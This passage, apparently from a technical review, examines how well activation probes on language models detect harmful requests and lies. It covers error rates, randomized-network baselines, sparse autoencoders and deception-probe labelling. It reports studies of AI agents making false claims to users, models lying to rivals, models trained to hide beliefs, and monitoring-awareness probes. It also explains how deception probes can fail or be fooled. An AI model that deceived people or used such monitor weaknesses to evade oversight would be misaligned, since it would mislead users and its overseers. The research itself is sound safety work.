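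Both teams found ways to reduce the loss. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe noticeably by adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would run. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify the message, and read the activations at the end of the instruction. This raised the average AUROC on unfamiliar collections by up to about 4 points. The instruction worked about as well with the meaningless classes "A" and "B" as with "malicious" and "benign", and David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects actual harmfulness.

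### Thresholds and base rates

AUROC averages a detector's performance over every false positive rate, including rates nobody would accept. A detector that catches nothing at false positive rates below 1 percent, and everything above that, still has an AUROC of 0.99. For this reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured the area under the curve with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale, and only between 0.1 and 10 percent. McKenzie and colleagues report an average AUROC above 0.91, but their best probe caught only 43 percent of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The best language model in their comparison caught 55 percent.

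Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a sharper contrast in *AgentDecept*. They gave AI agents everyday tasks such as returning a purchase, put them under pressure, and had a language model judge whether their reports to the user were deceptive. A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Google's Gemini models. With the threshold set for false alarms on 1 percent of neutral turns, the probe caught 18.9 percent of the runs with false claims. It caught 56.8 percent at a 2 percent false-alarm rate and all of them at 5 percent.

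There were only 37 such runs, and the percentages represent 21, 7 and all 37 of them, so different results in a few runs could change the percentages substantially. The false positive rate is per turn, while recall is per run, and runs averaged 16 turns across the benchmark. If false alarms occurred independently across turns, a 2 percent rate would produce at least one false alarm in about 28 percent of 16-turn runs.

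The AUROC suggests a much lower figure, provided that it compares whole runs, as the recall does. At the 2 percent setting, the probe missed 16 runs with false claims, so any run without false claims that set off an alarm must have scored higher than all 16. An AUROC of 0.979 means that a run without false claims outscores a run with them in only 2.1 percent of pairs, so at most about 5 percent of the runs without false claims can have set off an alarm. The false alarms must then have clustered in a few runs. Users need a direct count of the flagged runs to know how many to investigate.

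Zhang and colleagues fed the agents' transcripts to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations instead of the agents' own. The result therefore concerns what a second model's activations reveal about a transcript, and it depends on whether the labels correctly identify deception.

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if harmful cases are rare. Suppose a service handles one million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, and its probe has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate. The probe catches 900 harmful conversations and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The table compares this with two alternatives. In the last row, a second classifier checks every flag and confirms 95 percent of the correct ones and 2 percent of the false ones.

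| System | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 1% false positives | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Probe, 0.1% false positives | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| Probe at 1%, then second classifier | 855 | about 200 | 81% |

The first system would be intolerable if it refused every conversation it flagged, since eleven out of twelve refusals would be mistakes. It works well as a first stage because the second classifier reads only about 1 percent of the traffic. The share of flags that are mistakes depends as much on how rare harm is as on how accurate the probe is. If only one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, the same probe would catch nine harmful conversations and still raise about 10,000 false alarms.

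### Judging a filter by its errors

Probes like Google's and Anthropic's only classify the input or the conversation, so error rates on realistic data test them directly. Such a filter would still catch the same attacks even if a probe on an untrained network were equally accurate. Independence from the model's training is therefore not a defect in a filter, as it is in a saliency map meant to explain the model.

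Knowing what a probe responds to helps predict where it will fail, which is why the harmless questions with alarming words are useful. But those questions test the probe's error rate on well-chosen data, and using them requires no theory of what the model represents.

Anthropic also makes a claim about the model's internal state. It writes that Claude's activations reflect something like "this seems harmful" before the model has decided what to do, and compares the probe's readings to "gut intuitions". A low refusal rate does not support this claim. The finding that the probe and a separate classifier make different mistakes doesn't establish it either, because two text classifiers of different designs could also differ in this way.

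Realistic error rates are hard to measure, however. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about ten harmful ones. If the probe catches nine of those ten, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to nearly 100 percent. An auditor therefore has to collect or write most of the harmful examples. The test set should also include long prompts, unfamiliar phrasing and harmless requests that look dangerous.

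## Probes tested against randomized networks, 2025 to 2026

Error rates can show that a probe is a good filter, but not that the model has learned anything about the property the probe detects. Alain and Bengio's probes, for example, could classify handwritten digits using an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) turned the comparison with untrained networks into a statistical test for probes, much as the 2018 tests had done for saliency maps.

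The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time tested so many small brain regions that some appeared to predict social emotions.

The usual mistake with probes is to compare their accuracy only with guessing. A probe on almost any network will do better than guessing if the input reveals the answer.

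### Counting the random copies

The test has four steps:

1. Train a probe on the network's activations and measure its accuracy on new examples.
2. Make B copies of the network with the same architecture but random weights.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on each copy, using the same examples and labels, and measure its accuracy.
4. Count the copies whose probes do at least as well as the original probe, and calculate

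p = (1 + number of copies scoring at least as well) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 randomized copies do at least as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. A network no different from the randomized ones would rank that high only about 4 percent of the time, so the trained network passes at the usual threshold of 0.05. The 4 and the 101 both include the trained network itself, so p can never be zero. The smallest possible p is about 0.01 with 100 copies and just under 0.05 with 20, which is why Méloux and colleagues consider 20 copies enough to run the test.

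An auditor who tests many layers is more likely to get a false finding than one who runs a single test, which was also the problem in the salmon study. The language model BERT, for example, has 12 layers. To keep the chance of any false finding to at most 5 percent, the auditor can divide the significance threshold by 12, but would then need at least 239 randomized copies, even if the trained network outperformed every copy. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each copy also addresses the problem and requires fewer copies.

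A tiny difference can also produce a low p. If 100 random copies all scored between 80.0 and 80.2 percent and the trained network scored 80.3, p would be 0.01.

### Sentiment, grammar and geography

Méloux and colleagues first trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews, using BERT's average activations for 1,000 texts. The probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on randomized copies of the network. The paper's first version used 20 copies, so at the usual significance threshold, at least one copy must have matched or beaten BERT at each layer. The trained network did better relative to the randomized ones in later layers, and a larger sample might have revealed a significant difference there.

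In the next experiment, probes identified parts of speech in 500 sentences. They were most accurate on BERT's middle layers, the only layers where they significantly outperformed probes on the random copies. That lead was much smaller than their lead over always guessing the most common tag.

The last experiment revisited a well-known claim from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). Gurnee and Tegmark had fed place names to language models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They called coherent representations of space and time basic ingredients of a fuller model of the world. Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia-160m, a small open model, and on 100 copies that kept its trained word embeddings but had random weights in all the layers above.

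Each probe's score is its R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. A probe on the embeddings alone scored about 0.45, and passing the embeddings through random layers lowered the score to about 0.38. (The paper's first version gave 0.12 for the embeddings, which can't be right if random layers lowered the score to 0.38.) Probes on the trained layers scored slightly higher than probes on the random ones, and by the end of the network the gap was about 25 standard deviations. A small gap can be that many standard deviations because the random networks' scores hardly vary. If their standard deviation were 0.002, a gap of 0.05 would be enough.

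Méloux and colleagues conclude that the model learns to encode space beyond the geometry already in its embeddings. Supporting that conclusion would require the trained layers to beat the 0.45 that the embeddings reach alone, not just 0.38.

### Why random networks do so well

A network with random weights still gives every word its own list of numbers. Suppose it turns "great" into (1, 2) and "dull" into (3, 1). A probe with weights (−0.6, 0.8) scores the words +1 and −1. A review that contains "great" twice and "dull" once has average activations of (5/3, 5/3), so its score is 1/3, the average of +1, +1 and −1. The probe is in effect counting words, which only requires the network to give different words different numbers. With 768 activations, as in BERT, a linear probe can assign arbitrary scores to up to 768 words. Random layers mix the words together, but evidently not enough to stop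 a probe from telling them apart.

Méloux and colleagues caution that failing the test against randomized networks does not mean the information is absent. BERT's activations reveal whether a review is positive, since probes can predict this from them well above chance. But much of that information is already in the words, so the probes' accuracy is not evidence that BERT learned to represent sentiment. According to the revised paper, the important measure is how much higher probes score on the trained network than on the random ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a useful contrast would be a task whose answer a linear probe cannot read from the words.

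A probe may pass the test even when the tags it predicts are meaningless. In Li and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, a linear probe predicted random tags better from the trained network than from the random one. If other random copies scored about the same, the random tags would pass the test simply because training had made the words easier to identify. That would contradict the first version's claim that no dead-salmon results can remain if the copies have entirely new weights.

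An auditor can allow for this by also running the test on random labels. In the GPT-2 experiment, the trained network led by 51 percentage points on the real tags and by 13 points on the random ones. The difference between these two leads is better evidence of learned grammar than either lead alone.

### Frozen probes and rotated activations

Applying the 2018 test to probes is informative only if the probe is refit to the randomized network. The most literal version of the test would randomize the model and leave the probe unchanged, but the probe's weights fit the trained network's particular activations. In a random network, the same positions hold unrelated numbers, so the probe's scores become roughly random. This would happen both to an excellent probe and to one that had only learned to recognise a few words, so an auditor couldn't use the result to tell them apart.

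A frozen probe can even fail on a model that behaves exactly as before. Imagine rotating all the activations in a layer, as one might turn a map on a table, and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate. The model's output stays the same. Here is request A from the toy example of harmful requests, under a rotation that turns (h₁, h₂) into (0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂, 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂):

| | Before rotation | After rotation |
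|---|---|---|
| Activations for request A | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 1.3) |
| Score from the frozen probe, weights (2, −1) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Weights of the refitted probe | (2, −1) | (2.2, 0.4) |
| Score from the refitted probe | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum of the squared weights | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of the weights without their signs | 3 | 2.6 |

At a threshold of 1, the frozen probe now flags none of the eight toy requests. The refitted probe gives every request the same score as before.

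This is no accident of the numbers. Training a linear probe usually means minimising

Σ loss(w·h, label) + λ‖w‖²

where the last term is an L2 penalty, a charge on the squared weights that limits overfitting. For any rotation M, (Mw)·(Mh) = w·h and ‖Mw‖² = ‖w‖². Rotating the weights along with the activations therefore changes neither the scores nor the penalty. Whatever weights were best before, their rotated version is best afterwards. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved this for logistic regression, the most common kind of linear probe. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) contains a similar proof for a probe without a penalty, trained in tiny steps from weights of zero.

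Méloux and colleagues include random rotations in their list of possible comparisons. Rotation is useless for testing a refitted linear probe with an L2 penalty, because all 100 rotated copies tie with the original, giving p = 101/101 = 1 no matter how good the probe is. It is a sensible comparison for claims about individual activations, such as the claim that a particular unit responds to flattery. Rotation also affects probes with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute values of the weights, and probes trained on activations that have each been rescaled to the same spread.

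Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, extend the argument to different models. They prove that if two models always give the same output scores, then under certain conditions a linear transformation converts one model's final-layer activations into the other's. Every linear probe on one model therefore has a linear counterpart on the other that gives the same scores. The transformation may stretch the activations as well as rotate them, and stretching changes the L2 penalty, so a refitted probe may not match that counterpart exactly. The practical lesson is still that if a frozen probe stops working after a company updates its model, this does not by itself show that the model has lost the information.

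### Interpretable features in random networks

A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to find meaningful features in a first one without labels. It learns to rebuild a layer's activations by adding up a few features from a very large set. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the largest model, the autoencoder rebuilt a layer's 4,096 activations from 32 features at a time, out of 262,144.

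There were too many features to inspect by hand, so Heap and colleagues took 100 from each autoencoder and had a language model write a short explanation of each, based on texts in which the feature was active. They then marked tokens in other texts and had the model use the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. A high AUROC on this task means the explanation fits the feature.

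They compared the trained models with three random versions and a control:

- All the weights were random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- The weights were random except for the trained embeddings.
- The weights were Pythia's published starting weights, from before any training.
- In the control, the network was the trained one, but every token got fresh random noise in place of its embedding.

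In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random versions did worse in the smallest models. On some measures, random weights with the trained model's mean and variance gave results closer to the trained model's than the starting weights did. An auditor who reports a random baseline should therefore explain how they drew the random weights.

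The control shows that the explanations depended on each word having consistent numbers. A simple argument suggests why random layers leave this structure intact. Suppose an activation list is x = Dz, where z records the few features present in the text and D assigns each feature a direction. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying by random weights keeps the same few features and changes only their directions, so an autoencoder can still find them. Real networks do more than multiply, but in small simulations random layers kept or even strengthened this pattern.

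Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate a feature. They calculated the entropy of the feature's activation across tokens, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is token i's share of the total. In bits, the entropy is 0 for a feature that responds only to "bank" and 2 for one that responds equally to four tokens. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In random models, the features mostly continued to respond to one or a few tokens.

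An explanation such as "the word 'bank'" can be correct for a feature of a random network, so the high scores show that explanations match features but not that training produced those features. Heap and colleagues do not rule out that autoencoders find more in trained models, and they cite work on chess in which autoencoders recovered far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

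Some methods easily separate trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features in a model's raw activations without training a classifier. Its average scores were between 0.76 and 0.84 for three trained models and between 0.60 and 0.68 for random versions of them. Of the 175 features it looked for, none reached the required score of 0.75 in two of the random models, and 11 did in the third. Little in the method can be fitted to a random network, which may be why it finds so few features there.

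### Choosing what to compare with

Each baseline leaves a different part of the model's knowledge in place:

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a higher score for the trained model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The words and the architecture | Training helped, perhaps only by making words easier to identify |
| Later layers random | Trained embeddings as well | The later layers add something |
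| Earlier checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Later training added something |
| Text-only classifier | The words, and anything the classifier learned elsewhere | The model makes the information easier to read than the classifier does |

In the geography experiment, Méloux and colleagues randomized the later layers but kept Pythia's trained embeddings, which carry much of the model's information about where places are. Their comparison therefore tested only what the later layers add. If they had randomized the embeddings too, the copies would probably have scored far below 0.38, because most place names in the test were new to the probe and random embeddings contain no information about an unfamiliar name. The trained network's lead would then have looked much larger. Both comparisons are legitimate, but only the one with randomized embeddings would support a claim that training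 taught the model some geography.

Probing a model's checkpoints can show when it learned something. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) trained a new probe at each checkpoint in a series, using several sets of paired sentences. Probes could detect one kind of moral distinction 4,000 training steps before another. For one of the two, the probe also had to beat a word-frequency classifier by at least 10 percentage points, to guard against a probe that merely recognises words. An auditor could similarly compare a model before and after the training that supposedly gave it some property, but the company would have to hand over the older weights.

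A text-only classifier needs no access to the model, so outsiders can run it with only labelled transcripts. It can also be harder to beat than a random network. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, returned to the place names and replaced the model's activations with static word vectors, lists of numbers that summarise which words tend to occur near each other. Each word has one fixed vector, and a name's vector is the average of its words' vectors. These vectors predicted coordinates with an R² between 0.50 and 0.59, higher than Pythia-160m's embeddings, though the two studies split the data differently. Probes on the much larger Llama-2 models had reached 0.88 to 0.91.

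Much of Llama-2's lead came from putting places in the right country, which can be enough to produce a high R². If one country has towns at latitudes 50 and 52 and another has towns at 10 and 12, predicting 51 for both towns in the first and 11 for both in the second gives an R² of 0.998, although the predictions do not show which town in either country is further north. A real map would be expected to order places well within countries, but Barenholtz found that none of the representations did.

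Some of the language models' remaining lead over word vectors came from distinguishing places that share a name, since two towns with the same name have the same word vector. When each Wikipedia article had its own fixed vector instead, a probe on those vectors matched the probe on Pythia-2.8B at predicting coordinates and the probe on Llama-2-7B at predicting the years in which historical figures died.

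Barenholtz applied the same method to claims about inner states. Word vectors separated sentences about pain from matched control sentences with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. They also identified the emotion in short stories with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, even though the writing instructions forbade naming it. Forbidding the name is a weak control because stories about grief, for example, share other words besides "grief".

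The language models may still have a map or a representation of pain despite these results. Static vectors are trained on billions of words, so a tie with them means only that word associations could explain the probe's success. They are also a stronger baseline than a word-count classifier, which has no information about words missing from its training examples.

Probes sometimes clearly beat text-only classifiers. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to recognise which capabilities a user's request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were right 79 percent of the time on the feature each request was designed to disguise. Two text-only classifiers were each right about 62 percent of the time, one based on short phrases and the other on E5, a neural network that turns sentences into lists of numbers. In McKenzie and colleagues'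 study of high-stakes conversations, a word-frequency classifier trained on the same synthetic data as the probe did significantly worse on the evaluation sets.

### Which claims need a random baseline

When a probe is used to make a claim about the input, its error rates matter more than its result on the randomized-network test. Méloux and colleagues argue that even tools judged by their usefulness need a baseline, but for a probe used as a filter, the useful baseline is a text classifier that takes little compute, because an operator could run that instead.

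The test matters most for claims about a model's internal state. If an auditor claims that a model represents a reply as flattery, but the auditor's probe does as well on randomized copies of the model, the probe's accuracy does not support the claim. Beating the copies is not enough on its own, since training may only have made flattering words easier to identify. The probe should also beat a good text-only classifier, preferably on examples with misleading wording.

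Testing a probe against a randomized network cannot show whether the trained model uses the information the probe finds. A model may well rely on the word "awful" to judge a review even though a random network encodes that word just as clearly, so failing the test does not refute the claim that the model uses it. Passing does not confirm the claim either, because a trained network can encode information that plays no part in its answers, as Ravichander and colleagues found with tense. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark went beyond probing. They looked for individual neurons that respond to place or time and altered them to see whether the model depended on them. Barenholtz's word vectors do not challenge that evidence, because they record word associations and have no behaviour to alter.

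## What does a deception probe measure? 2023 to 2026

Unlike a request for help with a cyberattack, a lie often can't be identified from the text alone. When a model replies "I don't know", the reply is honest if the model doesn't know and a lie if it does. Before training a deception probe, researchers must label examples as lies or honest answers, usually by inferring what the model believes. A randomized-network baseline can show that the probe relies on something the model learned, but not that it detects lying.

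### From truth probes to deception probes

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2023) searched activations for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, without labels. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2024) used labelled statements. One simple method subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones and uses the difference as the probe's weights.

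Whether a statement is true and whether a model is lying are different questions, since a model that copies out a false sentence on request deceives nobody. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) therefore trained probes on the difference between honest and deceptive instructions in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe as follows:

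1. Put simple factual statements after a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) that tells the model either to be honest or to deceive.
2. Cut the last five words off each statement.
3. Record one layer's activations for the last five tokens that remain, and train a classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.
4. In use, average the probe's scores over the tokens of the model's reply.

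*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes in scenarios where models deceived spontaneously, such as one about insider trading. Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the AUROC as between 0.96 and 0.999. Recall was at least 96 percent at a 1 percent false positive rate, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered recall to 73.2 percent and did not affect the AUROC.

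The training label in this design is "the instruction was deceptive", which is not quite "the model lied". Suppose the two instructions are equally common, and d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates at which the model lies under each. Jayabahu shows that in adversarial trials, where the model is talking to a rival, the two labels agree at a rate of

½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

If a model lies 5 percent of the time under the honest instruction and 70 percent of the time under the deceptive one, and both are used equally often, labels based on the instruction match whether the model lied in 82.5 percent of cases. Jayabahu also inserted replies that gave no answer and so could not be lies, and probes still distinguished the two instructions.

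The insider-trading result is stronger evidence because nobody had directly told the model to deceive. But a probe can respond to the subject of deception without detecting a lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) lists several things that truth and deception probes have picked up by mistake, including negation, how probable a text is, writing style and scenarios that merely involve deception.

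Models may also represent different types of deception differently. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes aimed at particular types of deception. In 8 of 16 cases, the probe aimed at a type was among the three best at detecting it. Many probes also did well at detecting evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which suggests the probes partly share a more general signal.

### What counts as a lie

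In November 2025, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet had the examples needed to test a deception detector properly. They focused on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome, and identified three reasons why an apparent example might be mislabeled.

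A model may deceive by reflex. Researchers have fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, and it is probably carrying out a trained response rather than trying to make Alice believe anything. Strategic deception depends on what the deceiver believes. A bluffing poker player, for example, would act differently if they knew their opponent could see the cards. To distinguish reflexive from strategic deception, Smith and colleagues recommend changing what the model has reason to believe and observing whether its behaviour changes.

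A model that says something false may also be playing a part. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether a facility has had a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a thriller scene, describing its own rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the President that everything was secure. This would count as dishonest under MASK, but an actor who speaks false lines is not trying to fool the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, most rated them much less plausible than prompts from real users. Smith and colleagues concede that the question itself may have made the models more likely to call prompts implausible.

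The prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince it otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answer "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake. Gemini's persistence is suggestive but doesn't prove this, since a determined liar would also persist, as Smith and colleagues point out about interrogation in general.

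They considered five ways around these problems and thought all of them useful but insufficient:

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Detect statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions | Examples are easier to produce | Someone must still establish the belief and decide how to treat role-play |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A stated plan to deceive is usually clear | Lies the model does not write about get the label "honest" |
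| Fine-tune a model to hold a known belief and hide it | The model can lie often and persistently | Someone must check that it really holds the belief |
| Study agents in realistic settings | Actions can contradict words | The behaviour has more possible explanations |
| Hope that detectors trained on simple lies also catch strategic ones | This kind of generalisation has often worked in machine learning | There are no agreed strategic cases to test it on |

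How much these difficulties matter depends on how the detector is used. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one of many tools for finding problems, from a strong hope, that they will support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. A detector that reacts to misbehaviour in general could satisfy the weak hope, but an auditor who reports that a model has no hidden goal needs the strong hope to be true.

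Wrong labels can also make a good probe look bad. Model organisms, which researchers train to have a known hidden property, may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to lie about. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that they held those beliefs. One model was supposed to believe that the user was a woman and deny knowing it. When questions indirectly depended on the user's gender, it assumed the user was a man 23 percent of the time. If a model has only learned to recite a denial, a lie detector that doesn't flag the denial may be correct.

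### A game with an ally and a rival

Two labels can coincide so completely that no amount of training data separates them, even when everyone agrees on the facts. Jayabahu built a small game to demonstrate this. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for instance "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

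In the main version, the model answers with one of two letters. The probe reads the activations just before the answer. The code linking letters to bits changes on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting which letter the model is about to write. Jayabahu trained some models with rewards for playing correctly and gave others written instructions to deceive rivals.

| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer |
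|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose someone trains a truth probe only on ally trials, as a company might if it had plenty of honest examples and no known lies. In these trials, the true bit always equals the prescribed answer, so training a probe to predict either one uses the same labels and produces the same weights. Testing the probe on new ally trials can't distinguish between the two, because the labels match there too. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

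A toy layer with two activations shows what can go wrong. The first activation is 1 or −1, depending on the true bit, and the second is 3 or −3, depending on the prescribed answer. The second is larger because the model is about to give that answer. On ally trials, where the two activations have the same sign, training a probe with the usual penalty on large weights gives weights in the ratio 1 to 3, because that ratio separates the trials with the smallest weights. Training on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label, puts all the weight on the first activation.

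| Trial | Activations | Score, trained on allies only, weights (1, 3) | Score, trained on both, weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit 1 | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| Ally, bit 0 | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |
| Rival, bit 1 | (1, −3) | −8 | 1 |
| Rival, bit 0 | (−1, 3) | 8 | −1 |

The ally-only probe is always right on allies and always wrong on rivals, even though the activations contain the true bit in both cases. If the first activation were the larger one, the same training would produce a probe that is right on both, so the labels alone do not determine which probe results.

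On rival trials, the two possible readings of the probe are mirror images. AUROC counts the pairs in which a case labelled 1 scores above a case labelled 0. The prescribed answer is now 1 minus the true bit, so changing from one label to the other swaps the two members of every pair. Each pair that counted as correct becomes incorrect and the reverse, while a tie counts as one half either way. Therefore

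AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

For example, suppose a probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.6 to two rival trials with a true bit of 1, and 0.5 and 0.9 to two with a true bit of 0. Of the four pairs that combine a trial from each group, the probe ranks one correctly when judged against the true bit (AUROC 0.25) and the other three correctly when judged against the prescribed answer (AUROC 0.75).

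Jayabahu found an extreme case in Google's Gemma-2-9B, which lied to the rival on every trial tested after reward training. At the last layer, the ally-only truth probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. By the rule above, the same probe detects the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.994. When Jayabahu trained a probe on ally and rival trials together, its AUROC for the true bit was 1.000 on the same activations. A researcher who saw only the 0.006 might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it.

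The reversal is common but not inevitable. In two reward-trained models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-only probes still detected the true bit, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Where the probe did reverse at the last layer, it had often worked perfectly at an earlier one. A low score is therefore a reason for an auditor to examine more layers and more kinds of example before drawing conclusions about what the model is hiding.

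### Refitting can create a difference

Jayabahu also compared frozen and refitted truth probes on one instructed model, Llama-3.1-8B, using 14 variants of the system prompt and the same weights throughout. A single frozen probe, fitted on a reference prompt, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 across all 14 variants. Probes refitted on each variant's ally trials had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. Taken alone, the low scores could suggest that some prompts reversed the model's representation of truth.

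For one variant, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so an auditor who checked either probe only on honest examples would have found no fault in it.

Frozen probes are not always better than refitted ones, though. Jayabahu applied frozen probes to a harder version of the game, in which the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 in later layers. Reporting both results is sensible because a gap between them is a sign that the probe may have changed rather than the model.

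The recovery to 1.000 may partly reflect more training data, because the probe trained on both kinds of trial saw about twice as many examples and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. The harder version gives some evidence against simple copying, because probes did no better than chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only later, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. But in that version, all three attempts to teach a model to lie selectively through reward training failed.

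The results also do not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the successful probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Jayabahu does not claim that perfect aliasing caused the failures of other published deception probes. The remedy also requires labelled lies, which an auditor may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

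### Why shuffled labels miss this fault

An obvious check on a suspicious probe is to shuffle the labels, train it again and see whether it still does well. A probe that reads the prescribed answer would pass. Suppose someone assigns the bits at random across the ally trials. Half the trials with activations (1, 3) will then have the label 1 and half the label 0, and the same is true of the trials with activations (−1, −3). No weights can predict such labels in new trials, so every probe falls to chance:

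| What the original probe reads | AUROC on allies, true labels | AUROC on allies after retraining on shuffled labels | AUROC on rivals, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Prescribed answer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Shuffling the labels breaks their link to both the true bit and the prescribed answer, so the drop to 0.5 shows only that the original success did not come from fitting noise. A control task, which uses consistent random labels, measures memorisation and would not reveal the fault either. The two probes behave differently only in the last column, where the candidate labels disagree.

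In 2026, a researcher informally reported on a forum that a probe trained to detect whether a model believes someone is monitoring it had an AUROC of 1.00. The AUROC fell to 0.50 when the researcher deleted a single tag from the prompt, but deleting a random passage of the same length hardly changed it. The researcher concluded that the probe detected the tag and not a belief. The result doesn't quite establish this, because the tag was also how the model could tell that someone was monitoring it, so a genuine awareness probe might have failed too. But the perfect score was no evidence for the belief, because the tag and the supposed belief had always occurred together. A better test would convey the monitoring in other words, or include the tag where it implies no monitoring.

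### Lies and honest answers in the same words

The strictest way to separate a lie from its wording is to compare it with an honest reply in the same words. Al Zami and colleagues used a collection in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, though they have been shown to know them. Of the 139 lies by Llama-3.3-70B, 125 are denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without reading any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916.

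The researchers had models play deceptive and honest characters, and used the difference between their average activations in the two roles as a lie detector. One version, based on characters who deny what they know, flagged 88 percent of Llama's lies in this collection, but also 95 percent of the honest denials.

Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The three main detectors based on characters scored between 0.71 and 0.72, above the level expected from guessing. Randomly chosen directions scored up to 0.733 on the same replies. The researchers used the central 95 percent of scores from 1,000 random directions as the range a detector must beat. This comparison is useful because the lies and the honest replies answer different questions, and even an arbitrary direction can pick up some of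 that difference.

A detector based on whether the model knew the answer did better. The researchers wrote the same denials after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then took the difference in average activations. The detector scored 0.793 on Llama's identical replies and 0.840 on those of a Mistral model, where random directions reached 0.755. It barely beat random directions on a Qwen model and failed on a Gemma model, though the Gemma test had only 34 lies. Even where the detector succeeded, it may have been responding to differences in the questions' subject matter.

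### The FIBS study

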